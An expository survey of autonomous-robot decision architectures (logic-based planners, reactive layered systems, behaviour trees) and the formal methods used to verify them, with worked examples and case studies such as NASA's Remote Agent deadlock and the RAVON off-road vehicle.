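# Decision architectures for autonomous robots and how hard each is to verify

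## Robot decision-making and what it means to verify it

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its own actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Common examples are driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, planetary rovers and household assistants. By contrast, engineers control the surroundings of a welding robot on an assembly line so tightly that they can predict everything it will do, even if its software is sophisticated. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes such machines as automated rather than autonomous. An autonomous robot receives a goal and works out how to reach it in places its designers could only partly foresee, so nobody can list and test every situation it will meet.

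How much anyone can prove about an autonomous robot depends a good deal on its decision architecture, which is how the part that chooses actions is organised. This includes what that part stores and the steps it takes, in order, to compute a choice. A robot can deduce its actions by logic, follow reactive rules, run a belief-desire-intention program, or use a deep or spiking neural network.

### Sensing, deciding, acting

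All five architectures sit inside the same loop. Perception software turns sensor readings into usable information, such as "person two metres ahead". The decision-maker picks an action, low-level control turns it into motor commands, and the sensors then measure the changed world. Low-level control is mostly feedback control, in which a program measures the gap between a sensor reading and a target value and adjusts the motors to close it. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual software as a stack, with hardware control at the bottom, middleware (software that passes messages between components) above it, and decision-making on top.

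The top and bottom of the stack handle different kinds of information. The book chapter *Autonomous Systems Architectures* describes a satellite system in which the decision-maker works with true-or-false statements such as "a thruster is broken", while the controllers beneath it work with numbers such as a fuel pressure of 65.3. Leahy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty this creates for verification with a simple rule: on seeing a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away. The rule covers what the camera must recognise, what the software must choose and what the brakes must do, and each needs its own kind of mathematics. Proving that the decision-maker always chooses to stop for a detected pedestrian doesn't guarantee that the robot will stop, because the camera may miss the pedestrian.

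The earliest designs centred on reasoning. A logic-based robot stores facts and rules as logical sentences and uses them to derive a plan, a sequence of actions that should lead from the present state to the goal. Planning over a large model takes time, and the world may change before the plan is ready. Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, also objects that the design treats perception as separable from thought, whereas experiments on people show that expectation and context shape what they perceive.

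The best-known alternative to a central planner is the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks published in 1986. In this reactive design, layers of small state machines read the sensors directly, and a higher layer can override a lower one by inserting data into its connections. The robot responds fast, but a person may struggle to find which layer made it turn left.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents go back to the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. A BDI agent keeps explicit beliefs about the world, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted), and selects plans from a library. The program stores the reasons for a choice as data, so an engineer can inspect them. According to Bryson, the rival schools later converged. Designs that survived heavy use tended to acquire modules, a hierarchy for selecting actions,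 and a parallel process that monitors the surroundings for anything unexpected.

In *Sandor Veres on autonomous agents*, a 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, the control engineer Veres summed up three decades of this history as the transformation of old-fashioned symbolic AI into logic-based, subsumption, multi-layered and BDI programming. His list does not include learned policies. A deep neural network replaces the written program with layers of simple numerical units. A training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, often many millions of them, until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a reward. The trained network then maps sensor readings to actions. The newest kind, the vision-language-action model, maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. In a spiking neural network, each unit accumulates input over time and emits a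 pulse when it reaches a threshold, so the timing of the pulses carries information.

### Verification, validation and certification

Suppose a warehouse robot must stop whenever something comes within one metre. Verification means showing that the system, or a model of it, satisfies this precisely stated property. Validation means checking that the property, and the robot that meets it, are what the warehouse needs. A robot that passes verification can still fail validation, because one metre may be enough at walking pace but too little on a wet floor with a full load, and stopping may be the wrong response in front of a fire exit.

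*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, and stresses that this assessment is legal rather than scientific. The assessment may have to consider the system's reasons as well as its behaviour. In the paper's example, a car might break the speed limit because it holds a wrong belief about the limit or because it judged that speeding was the only way to avoid a crash. An observer at the roadside could not tell which.

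### Reading a temporal-logic formula

Formal verification needs the property in an unambiguous language. For behaviour over time, researchers mostly use temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The stopping rule becomes:

always (too close → eventually stopped)

Logicians write G(too_close → F stopped) to mean that at every moment of every run, if the robot is too close to something, then it is stopped at that moment or some later one. G stands for "globally" and F for "finally". The arrow means "if … then", so a robot that never gets too close satisfies the formula even if it never brakes.

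The formula sets no deadline, so a robot that keeps rolling for ten minutes before stopping satisfies it, and so does one that stops by hitting the wall. To exclude those cases, an engineer must add a time limit or a second property such as always (not collided). In most models, "too close" is a true-or-false signal from perception and not the distance itself, so the formula can hold for a robot that drives into windows because its range sensor cannot detect glass. Such assumptions about what the robot may sense and how the world responds make up the environment model, and every proof about a robot's effect on the world depends on one.

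The time limit also turns the stopping rule from a liveness property into a safety property. A safety property, such as "never collided", is one whose violation can be shown in a finite recording. No finite recording can show a violation of the liveness property "eventually stopped", because the robot might still stop later. With a limit of half a second, a recording that covers the half second is enough to show that the robot failed to stop in time. Other versions of temporal logic add probability, so an engineer can require the robot to stop in time with a probability of at least 0.99.

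### Five ways of gathering evidence

A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe system as safe, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) explains that no automatic tool can be both for every system, because verification is in general undecidable.

Testing runs the robot, or a simulation of it, to look for failures, and it is good at finding them. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field tests. But tests sample only some of the possible runs, so a clean record doesn't prove that the others are free of failures. Statistics can put a bound on the failure rate, but this can take a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one accident per million hours, an operator needs about three million hours without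 an accident. A hundred robots running day and night would take more than three years to reach that total, and they would be operating unverified the whole time.

Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a model, which consists of states and the permitted steps between them. To check the stopping rule, the tool searches for a run in which the robot gets too close and then never stops. In a finite model, such a run must contain a loop that the robot could repeat forever without stopping. If the tool finds such a run, it returns it to the engineer as a counterexample; if the search finishes without finding one, the rule holds for every run of the model. The method is sound and complete for finite models, but its weakness is state explosion, which means that the number of states grows exponentially as components or variables are added. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024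 combinations, and forty give about a trillion. Modellers use abstraction to reduce the number of states. In a swarm of identical robots, for instance, they count how many robots are in each state and ignore which ones, but this doesn't work if the robots differ. A result for the model also doesn't automatically apply to the robot.

With a theorem prover, an engineer builds a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, and the software checks each step. The proof can cover infinitely many states, including continuous positions and speeds. Mitsch and colleagues used the prover KeYmaera to show that a ground robot keeps a sufficient distance from fixed and moving obstacles, and Luckcuck and colleagues report that 85% of the proof steps ran automatically. Specialists had to complete the rest. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, since the property may be false or the engineer may not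 have found the proof.

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a robot could enter within a given time. For example, suppose a robot's position is known to within 0.1 metres and its speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. After half a second it has moved between 0.45 and 0.55 metres, which puts it between 0.35 and 0.65 metres beyond its nominal start, so it cannot have reached an obstacle at 0.8 metres. Computing the exact set is impractical for realistic dynamics, so tools compute a larger set that encloses it. This makes the analysis sound but not complete. If the larger set misses the obstacle, the robot cannot hit it in that time, but if the two overlap, the collision may be real or may result only from the overestimate, which tends to grow as the analysis covers a longer period.

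Runtime monitoring compares events in the running robot with a formal description of what should happen. A monitor is far simpler than the robot, so it is easier to verify, and it checks what actually happens rather than a model of the world. However, it gives no guarantee in advance, and it may not settle how the robot should respond to a problem. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but it cannot choose between braking earlier, driving only in easier conditions and coming to a halt. A monitor also cannot show that a robot has broken the stopping rule without a deadline, because the robot could still stop later. While the robot is still rolling, a monitor can report only "not yet", and one monitoring tool in the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues has the verdicts "currently true" and "currently false" for this situation.

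### The verification burden

The verification burden is all the work needed to get a trustworthy result. It has five parts: stating the property, modelling the robot's surroundings, computing whether the property holds, showing that the model matches the deployed system, and repeating these steps after a change.

A project can stall before any verification tool runs because the property to be verified is hard to state. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) describes the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous system as a significant bottleneck. "Too close" is easy to define for a range sensor, but nobody has a formula that defines "pedestrian" over the pixels of a camera image. Researchers can prove narrow properties of a trained network, but the missing requirements remain a problem. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018) was too sweeping when it declared learned components unverifiable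 on the grounds that nobody develops them from requirements.

Modelling the surroundings is even harder outdoors or in a home. Luckcuck and colleagues found that some studies ignored the environment and others assumed it was static and known in advance. That assumption doesn't work for a robot that has to map an unknown building. Probabilistic models can account for people moving around if someone supplies the probabilities, but no model includes events that its designers didn't think of.

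State explosion and undecidability make the verification computation difficult. The next step is what Luckcuck and colleagues call the last link, between a formal model and the program that runs on the robot. They found few projects that produced runnable code from a specification, and in those it was often unclear how the code related to the model. Neural networks have a small advantage here because an analyst can examine the trained network directly as a mathematical object, although the arithmetic on the robot's chip may differ slightly from that in the proof.

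A robot's verification may no longer hold after a new sensor, a software update or another round of training. A robot that learns while in service may invalidate its own proof. Leahy and colleagues consider robots that would update their own verification, but note that someone must then verify the part that does the verifying.

Computing time is the easiest figure for papers to report, but it measures only the third of these parts. A modeller can cut a run from hours to seconds by deleting half the variables, but must then argue that those variables did not matter. Monitoring also shifts the work. Only the monitor needs a proof, but somebody must first identify the unsafe situations it should catch, and Luckcuck and colleagues judge it extremely difficult to capture them all. Computing times are also not comparable across different properties. Proving that a network's steering command barely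 changes when an image gets slightly brighter may be quicker and easier than proving that the vehicle stops, but it establishes much less.

### What two surveys counted

The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues is the standard account of the field before learned policies became common. They searched the first five pages of Google Scholar results in May 2018, examined 156 papers and kept 63, all from 2007 onwards. Model checking appeared in 32 papers, theorem proving in three and runtime monitoring in three. Most papers (33) described the robot as a system of states and transitions, and 27 stated the properties in temporal logic. Luckcuck and colleagues suspect that model checking was the most common method because it is automatic and easy to explain to people without training in formal methods. The counts do not show that it suits robots best or that the proofs held on real machines. The survey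 mentions machine learning only in passing, as notoriously difficult to verify.

Two of its authors, Farrell and Luckcuck, also worked on a follow-up, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), which selected 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 out of 20,764 search results. Model checking was still the most common method, with 130 papers, followed by runtime verification with 24 and theorem proving with 18. However, the search terms named these three methods, which may have favoured them over others. The new search was also broader than the old one, so Azaiez and colleagues warn that comparing the two surveys is not straightforward. In 31 of the papers, researchers applied formal methods to at least one sub-symbolic component, such as a machine-learning model. The yearly number of such papers has tended to rise since 2018, but the highest, in 2024, was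 only six.

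## Logic-based robots: deducing and planning actions

A logic-based robot derives its plans from logical sentences written in much the same notation that verification tools use, so an engineer who wants to prove something about the robot's decisions already has part of the model.

### Opening a door in the situation calculus

The oldest notation of this kind is the situation calculus, which the computer scientist John McCarthy introduced in 1963. A situation is a history of actions. S0 is the starting situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from action a in situation s. A fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to the next, and Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in s.

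Suppose a robot is in a hall, in front of the closed door of a laboratory, and has to get inside. Two fluents are enough to describe this: Open(s) for "the door is open" and InLab(s) for "the robot is in the laboratory". The robot has four actions: open, close, enter and leave. The preconditions of the two that matter here are:

Poss(open, s) ≡ ¬Open(s)

Poss(enter, s) ≡ Open(s) ∧ ¬InLab(s)

The sign ≡ means "exactly when", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨, which appears below, means "or".

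The engineer must also state that the door is open after open and that the robot is in the laboratory after enter. These two sentences don't imply that the robot is still in the hall after it has opened the door, so the robot cannot prove that it may enter. This is an example of the frame problem, which is that a logical description has to cover everything that an action leaves unchanged. The obvious remedy is to write a separate axiom for each pairing of an action with a fluent it doesn't affect. The door robot needs only four of these axioms, but a robot with 100 actions and 200 fluents could need nearly 20,000.

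In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter showed how to replace them with one successor-state axiom per fluent. A fluent holds after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was already true and the action did not make it false:

Open(do(a, s)) ≡ a = open ∨ (Open(s) ∧ a ≠ close)

InLab(do(a, s)) ≡ a = enter ∨ (InLab(s) ∧ a ≠ leave)

The robot can now search for a sequence of possible actions that leads to a situation in which InLab is true. It cannot start with enter, because the door is closed in S0, but it can start with open, which leads to situation S1. The axiom for Open implies that the door is open in S1. The axiom for InLab implies that the robot is still outside, because it was outside before and open is a different action from enter. Both preconditions of enter therefore hold in S1, and after enter the robot is in the laboratory. The plan is to open the door and then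 enter, and the deduction that produced this plan also proves that it works.

That proof assumes that the successor-state axioms list every way a fluent can change. In the axiom for Open, only the robot's close action can shut an open door. If a draught shuts the door between the two steps, the robot will still deduce that it is open. Designers can add the draught as another action or make the robot look again before it moves, but both fixes require them to anticipate the draught.

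### Golog programs

Finding a long plan from axioms alone is slow. In 1997 Levesque and colleagues introduced Golog, a language in which an engineer writes the outline of the robot's behaviour and leaves some of the choices open. As *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) sets out, a Golog program is built from actions and tests. The engineer can put programs in sequence, offer a choice between two programs or between objects, and allow a program to repeat any number of times. A program for the door could be:

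(Open? | open) ; enter

The vertical bar marks a choice, and the semicolon means "followed by". In S0 the test Open? fails, so the interpreter must choose open before it can continue to enter. If the door were already open, the test would succeed and the robot would go straight in. In a larger example from Luckcuck and colleagues' survey, researchers wrote football tactics for RoboCup robots in Readylog, a dialect of Golog. Unlike BDI agents, Golog programs don't store goals and intentions as separate data.

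The extended version, ConGolog, adds processes that run at the same time. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes its meaning in terms of single steps. The formula Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) holds if one step of program δ in situation s can lead to situation s′ with program δ′ still to run, and Final(δ, s) holds if δ may stop in s. These steps form a graph, and a verifier can check a temporal property on it as on any other model. The graph may be infinite, however, which makes this difficult.

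No method can verify every Golog program. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) attributes this to Golog's use of first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects at once. For example, a program might test some formula φ and then crash. It can crash only if φ can be true at the start, so a tool that could verify every such program could also decide, for any first-order formula, whether it can be true. Church and Turing proved this impossible in 1936.

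According to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), early proofs about Golog programs were done by hand, and in 2008 Claßen and Lakemeyer built a system that verified non-terminating programs automatically. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) notes that this system might run forever. Researchers later looked for restrictions under which a verifier always reaches an answer.

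One group of results limits the logic to two variables, with counting, and lets the program choose objects only from a finite set. Verification is then decidable if every action is local-effect, meaning that it changes only facts about the objects it names. Opening door 3 is local-effect, but driving a loaded cart to the laboratory isn't, because it changes the location of every parcel on the cart without naming the parcels. Verification is also decidable if the effects are context-free, meaning that they don't depend on the situation in which the robot acts. Zarrieß and Claßen extended these results to acyclic descriptions, where a parcel's new location may depend on whether it is on the cart, as long as what is on the cart doesn't depend in turn on where the parcels are.

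A different restriction limits how many facts can be true at once. For example, a warehouse robot may handle an endless stream of parcels if there are never more than fifty in the building. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) proves that temporal properties are decidable under this restriction, even though the number of possible states is infinite. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the hardest cases take time exponential in the size of the problem. The result covers the description of the actions but does not carry over directly to programs, because a program's record of what remains to be done must also stay bounded. The paper leaves building a verification tool to future work.

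These results all concern what is possible in principle. To use one, an engineer has to fit the robot's world into the restricted form and then argue that the simplified version still matches the robot. The two 2024 works also address the related task of generating a controller that satisfies a temporal property, rather than checking one that an engineer wrote.

### STRIPS and PDDL planners

Most planners avoid general deduction by using a simpler description. In STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, a state is just the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. To apply an action, the planner removes the deleted facts, inserts the added ones and leaves everything else alone, so the frame problem does not arise. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard format for such descriptions,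 and the online *Survey* of logical frameworks for robots calls it the de facto standard for robot task planning. In PDDL, the action of going through the door looks like this:

    (:action enter
      :precondition (and (door-open) (in-hall))
      :effect (and (in-lab) (not (in-hall))))

A PDDL problem usually has two files. The domain file describes the actions, and the task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The planner substitutes the objects into the actions, a step called grounding, and then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

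A propositional STRIPS problem with n facts has up to 2ⁿ states, and its shortest plan can be exponentially long. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether such a problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Model checking faces the same state explosion. Unlike Golog verification in general, the planning problem is decidable, because the number of states is finite.

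### The planner, the plan and the description

A planning robot can fail because the planner's code has a bug, a particular plan doesn't work, or the description of the world is wrong, and each of these needs its own check.

Checking a plan takes little computation. A program called a validator starts from the initial state, tests the preconditions of each action, applies its effects and finally tests whether the goal holds. For the door this takes two steps. The validator does not search, so its work grows with the length of the plan instead of the number of possible states. A robot can therefore use a fast, unverified planner and check each plan before acting on it. But the validator must be correct, and Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) showed in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* that existing validators had bugs. They wrote one in the theorem prover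 Isabelle/HOL and proved that it follows a formal definition of a fragment of PDDL.

A validator cannot check a planner's report that no plan exists, because there is no plan to examine. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz used a verified program as a reference and found that a leading planner wrongly reported that some problems had no solution of a certain length. Such reports matter for safety because an engineer can prove that a robot can never reach a dangerous state by making that state the goal and showing that no plan leads to it.

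Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, explain why proving that no plan exists is much harder than checking a plan. A plan is its own evidence and is usually short, but evidence that no plan exists can be exponentially long unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal. Their system translates problems with action durations into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. An unverified model checker searches the automata and produces a certificate, which a verified program then checks. The proofs and code run to about 43,000 lines. The system proved 75 of 397 benchmark problems unsolvable, while five unverified methods proved between 2 and 146. In the two benchmark families where battery-powered robots carry pallets, it proved 68 of 368. The result still relies on an unverified grounder and PDDL parser,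 among other components.

Verifying a planner's code has recently become cheaper, because language models can now write many of the proofs. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, built a planner in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Proofs that Lean checked cover its grounding and search. Like many planners, it uses a heuristic h, an estimate of the cost of reaching the goal from a given state. The search is sure to find the cheapest plan if the heuristic never overestimates. It is enough to prove that h is zero at every goal and that

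h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′)

whenever an action a with cost c(a) leads from state s to state s′. The estimate then falls by at most the cost of each action and ends at zero, so at the start it cannot exceed the cost of any plan. If each action of the door robot costs one, the estimate could be 2 in front of the closed door, 1 in front of the open door and 0 in the laboratory.

For each of 13 planning domains, a language model wrote a heuristic and its proof, and Lean's proof checker checked the proof. This took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain on average. With these heuristics, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, against 272 for Scorpion, a leading unverified planner. Without a useful heuristic, the verified search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's on the competition tasks that both solved, a modest slowdown. The guarantee still depends on Lean's proof checker and compiler, the PDDL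 parser and the definitions of what PDDL means, and it doesn't cover claims that a task has no plan. The tests used planning benchmarks, not working robots.

None of this work protects against a wrong description, because every proof assumes the description is correct. Suppose the engineer forgets to list door-open as a precondition of enter. The planner returns a plan with one step, enter. The validator accepts it, and the proof that it is optimal is correct, but the robot drives into the door. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) proves that a plan accepted by its Lean checker also solves the original PDDL problem. This rules out errors in translating PDDL into Lean, but not errors in the PDDL itself.

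Some mistakes do produce contradictions. Before each search, LeanPlan checks the assumptions that its proof needs. These checks exposed an error in a competition benchmark file, which listed a floor tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so another robot could have moved onto the same tile. The missing door-open precondition creates no contradiction, so someone has to compare the description with a real door to find it.

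### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

A robot with a correct plan and a correct description still needs software to carry the plan out, and this software failed in NASA's Remote Agent. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues described Remote Agent in *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (1998) as an architecture for controlling spacecraft over long periods without human direction. It had a planner that turned mission goals into flexible plans, an Executive that carried them out, and a diagnosis program that detected failures and suggested repairs. In May 1999 it took control of the probe Deep Space 1.

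Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, report that they had examined part of the Executive two years earlier. The Executive ran many tasks at once, and a task that needed some condition to hold, such as a camera being switched on, first had to lock that condition. A background process compared the locks with the actual state of the spacecraft. In April and May 1997 the group modelled this mechanism for SPIN, a model checker. They reduced about 3,000 lines of program to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks, and checked two properties. One was that every task releases its locks before it ends. The other has the same form as the stopping rule for the warehouse robot:

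always (condition broken → eventually affected tasks informed)

The attempt exposed five errors, four of them caused by processes interleaving in unexpected ways. In one, the background process checked for changes, found none and then waited. If a change arrived between the check and the wait, the process missed the signal and went to sleep. The group proposed a critical section, which would stop any other process from running during that gap. The programmers said testing would probably not have found these errors.

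Each run of the model checker took at most 20 seconds, but building the model took about 12 person-weeks. The group simplified the program informally and did not prove that the model kept all of the program's errors. The analysis was therefore a good way to find faults, but it did not prove that the lock mechanism had none.

The Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May 1999 and had met 70% of its objectives when the Executive stopped responding the next day. Two of the Executive's processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same error, a missing critical section, in a different part of the code. The deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing, and Muscettola told McHale, an aerospace trade journalist, that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing it. It occurred only with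 a rare coincidence of timing, which tests cannot control, but a model checker covers such cases because it explores every order of events.

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 analysis missed this code. The analysis was meant to evaluate model checking, so the group had neither the task nor the resources to cover the whole Executive. Programmers also wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. Nobody repeated the analysis for the new code, although it contained a mistake that the group had already found and knew how to fix.

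The flight team found the cause within a day, and the Remote Agent met its remaining objectives that Friday. The engineers wrote a patch but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur. Meanwhile, the verification group tried to find the error over the weekend without being told where it was. Some members read the code on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a small model from those lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had reproduced the deadlock. Simplifying the code took only about two hours this time, because members recognised the pattern from 1997.

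## Reactive robots: layered behaviours, behaviour trees and synthesised controllers

A reactive robot chooses each action from its current sensor readings and a small amount of stored state, without planning ahead. If a draught shuts the laboratory door, the robot detects that the door is closed and responds. BDI agents also use reactive plans, but they select them according to explicit goals. A purely reactive program consists of small parts that are often easy to verify one at a time, but it is harder to verify how they behave together.

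### Brooks's layers

Most builders of mobile robots in the early 1980s divided the software into a sequence of modules for sensing, mapping, planning, execution and motor control. The robot could not run until every module existed. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) instead divided the software by what the robot should be able to do. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 adds aimless wandering, and level 2 adds exploration. The levels continue up to level 7, where the robot reasons about how objects behave. Engineers build and debug level 0 as a complete control system, then leave it unchanged and add the next layer on top.

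Each layer consists of modules that run in parallel. Each module is a small state machine with a few variables. Modules share no memory and communicate only by sending messages over fixed wires, and they don't acknowledge the messages they receive. Each input holds only the latest message, so a message is lost if another arrives before the module reads it. Brooks says this happened quite often.

Level 0 had six modules. Sonar turned readings from 12 range sensors into a map of obstacles around the robot. If the map showed anything straight ahead, Collide sent a halt signal to Forward, the module that drove the robot forwards. Feelforce treated each obstacle as a repulsive force and added up the forces. If the total was significant, Runaway sent a command to Turn, which rotated the robot and then passed the movement on to Forward.

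Level 1 added two more modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander picked a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid combined that heading with the force from Feelforce and sent the result to Turn. Runaway and Avoid could now send Turn conflicting commands. A higher layer can settle such a conflict by suppressing a module's input, which replaces the usual message with the layer's own for a fixed time, or by inhibiting a module's output, which blocks messages without replacing them. Avoid suppressed Runaway's commands. When Avoid had nothing to send, Runaway's commands reached Turn again, as they had before level 1 was added.

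The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without a collision, although Brooks adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

### Does a robot need a central model of the world?

Brooks had practical reasons for doing without a central model. Sensors make errors and contradict one another, and designers often have no direct way to convert sensor readings into the physical quantities a model needs. In a layered robot, each layer can use whichever readings suit its task, and if a higher layer is too slow, the lower ones still produce sensible behaviour. Brooks did use maps, with one in level 0, and he considered map-making crucial for later levels. His 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation" was more radical. According to the retrospective *Intelligence without Representation*, he later remarked that critics often accused the essay of advocating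 no representation at all.

David Kirsh argued in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991) that Brooks's approach suits only some tasks. He summarised it as exchanging representation for control, so that a robot that looks in the right place at the right time can use the world as its memory. He accepted this for tasks in which perception alone is enough to choose the next action and a good choice now never leads to a dead end later. Jigsaws meet these conditions because a piece that fits never stops another piece from fitting. But to make tea for guests, a robot has to work out how many cups it needs before it starts to pour. Kirsh argued that such tasks, and recovery from unexpected failures, need stored facts that the robot can combine and reason about, since wiring in a response to every possible failure would take a vast number of states.

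Safety properties differ in the same way. To stop within one metre of an obstacle, the robot only has to respond to its range sensor. Returning to the charging dock before the battery runs out is harder, because the charge needed depends on the distance to a dock that may be out of sight. The designer of a reactive robot has to use a local signal instead, such as "battery below 30%", and argue separately that 30% is always enough.

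### Ticking a behaviour tree

Behaviour trees are now a common way to organise reactive behaviour. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) explain in *BehaVerify* that these trees have replaced many hand-written state machines, partly because the number of explicit transitions in a state machine can grow with the square of the number of states.

The tree runs each time it receives a signal called a tick. Execution starts at the root and visits the branches from left to right. The leaves are checks, which return success or failure, and actions, which can also return "running" if they have not finished. Two kinds of inner node do most of the work:

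- A sequence runs its children in order for as long as they succeed. If a child returns failure or running, the sequence stops there and returns the same status. If all of them succeed, it returns success.
- A fallback, also known as a selector, runs its children in order for as long as they fail. If a child returns success or running, the fallback stops there and returns the same status. If all of them fail, it returns failure.

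This tree makes a robot recharge before it continues with its work:

    Fallback
      Sequence
        Battery low?
        Go to dock
      Go to goal

With a full battery, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback moves on to "Go to goal". When the battery is low, the check succeeds and "Go to dock" returns running. The sequence and the fallback return running too, and "Go to goal" does not run in that tick. The tree therefore satisfies the safety property

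always (battery low → not going to the goal)

provided that the battery reading doesn't change during a tick and "Go to dock" never returns failure. If an obstacle blocked the way to the dock and the action returned failure, the fallback would send the robot to its goal with a low battery.

Now exchange the two branches:

    Fallback
      Go to goal
      Sequence
        Battery low?
        Go to dock

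While the robot is travelling, "Go to goal" returns running and the fallback stops there. Execution never reaches the battery check, so the robot drives on until the battery is flat. The leaves are unchanged, so testing them separately would not reveal the fault.

### Small parts, many combinations

A robot with k behaviours of n states each can have up to nᵏ joint states. Brooks reported that eight states were enough for any of his modules. The six modules of level 0 therefore have at most 8⁶, or 262,144, joint states, and the fourteen modules of levels 0 to 2 have up to 8¹⁴, about 4.4 trillion. Many of these combinations can never occur, but the count excludes the variables, the messages waiting at the inputs and everything in the robot's surroundings.

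Timing adds further cases because suppression lasts for a fixed period. If Avoid's next message arrives after that period ends, a command from Runaway can get through first. An accurate model therefore needs clocks as well as states.

Some behaviour, which roboticists call emergent, arises only from the combination of modules and surroundings. Sonar errors sometimes led Brooks's robot to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. It drove towards the wall until the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the wall almost cancelled out, and then it stopped. Another module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal. This freed the robot, although no module had a rule about goals behind walls. Harmful behaviour can emerge in the same way, and checking each module separately would not find it.

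Emergence also weakens the benefit of leaving the lower layers unchanged. Suppose an engineer has proved that level 0 turns the robot away from approaching obstacles. Level 1 can suppress Runaway's commands, so the engineer has to prove the property again for Avoid. A proof about halting is more likely to remain valid, because levels 1 and 2 don't override the signal from Collide to Forward.

### The outdoor robot RAVON

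Proetzsch, Berns and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Safety Behaviours of the Outdoor Robot RAVON*, applied model checking to part of a behaviour-based robot in 2007. RAVON is a 400-kilogram off-road vehicle with a top speed of three metres per second. Where Brooks's modules override one another completely, each of RAVON's behaviours has an activity a between 0 and 1. If several behaviours propose different speeds u, a fusion module takes their weighted average:

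u = (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Suppose the navigation layer requests two metres per second with activity 1, and a nearby obstacle raises the activity of a slow-down behaviour to 0.5. The slow-down behaviour proposes a speed of zero and inhibits the navigation request, whose activity falls to 0.5. The weighted average is (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) / (0.5 + 0.5), or one metre per second. If the slow-down behaviour reaches activity 1, the commanded speed is zero.

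The group verified the part of the network that limits the vehicle's speed near obstacles and on steep ground. They rewrote it in Quartz, a language in which all behaviours compute their outputs in the same time step, so the late and lost messages of Brooks's design cannot occur. They then checked eight properties, including that the commanded speed never exceeds the requested speed, that the two are equal if there is no reason to slow down, and that the commanded speed is zero if an obstacle is very close or the vehicle tilts too far. For each "if … then" property, they also checked that the "if" part can happen, since the property would otherwise hold trivially.

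The model checker could not handle floating-point numbers, so the group used integers of three to eight bits. With three bits, the model had 1,024 reachable states, and checking all eight properties took 0.95 seconds. With eight bits, it had 33.6 million states and took 8.85 seconds. The time grew much more slowly than the number of states because the tool stores sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing them one by one.

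The group also tried a different fusion rule, in which the most active behaviour takes full control. The model checker showed that this broke some of the properties. In one version the vehicle stopped without slowing down first, and in another the commanded speed could exceed the requested speed.

A code generator turned the verified program into C code, which could replace the original module on the robot. This narrows the gap between model and robot that the Remote Agent analysis left open. But the proof covers only speed commands, not obstacle detection, braking or steering. Proetzsch and colleagues postponed verifying the complete network because it has an enormous number of states.

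### Verifying behaviour trees

*A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that translates any behaviour tree into a formal model, as the RAVON group did for one network. Engineers can check this model, then connect it to the robot's sensors and actions and run it, so they don't have to write a separate program and show that it matches the model.

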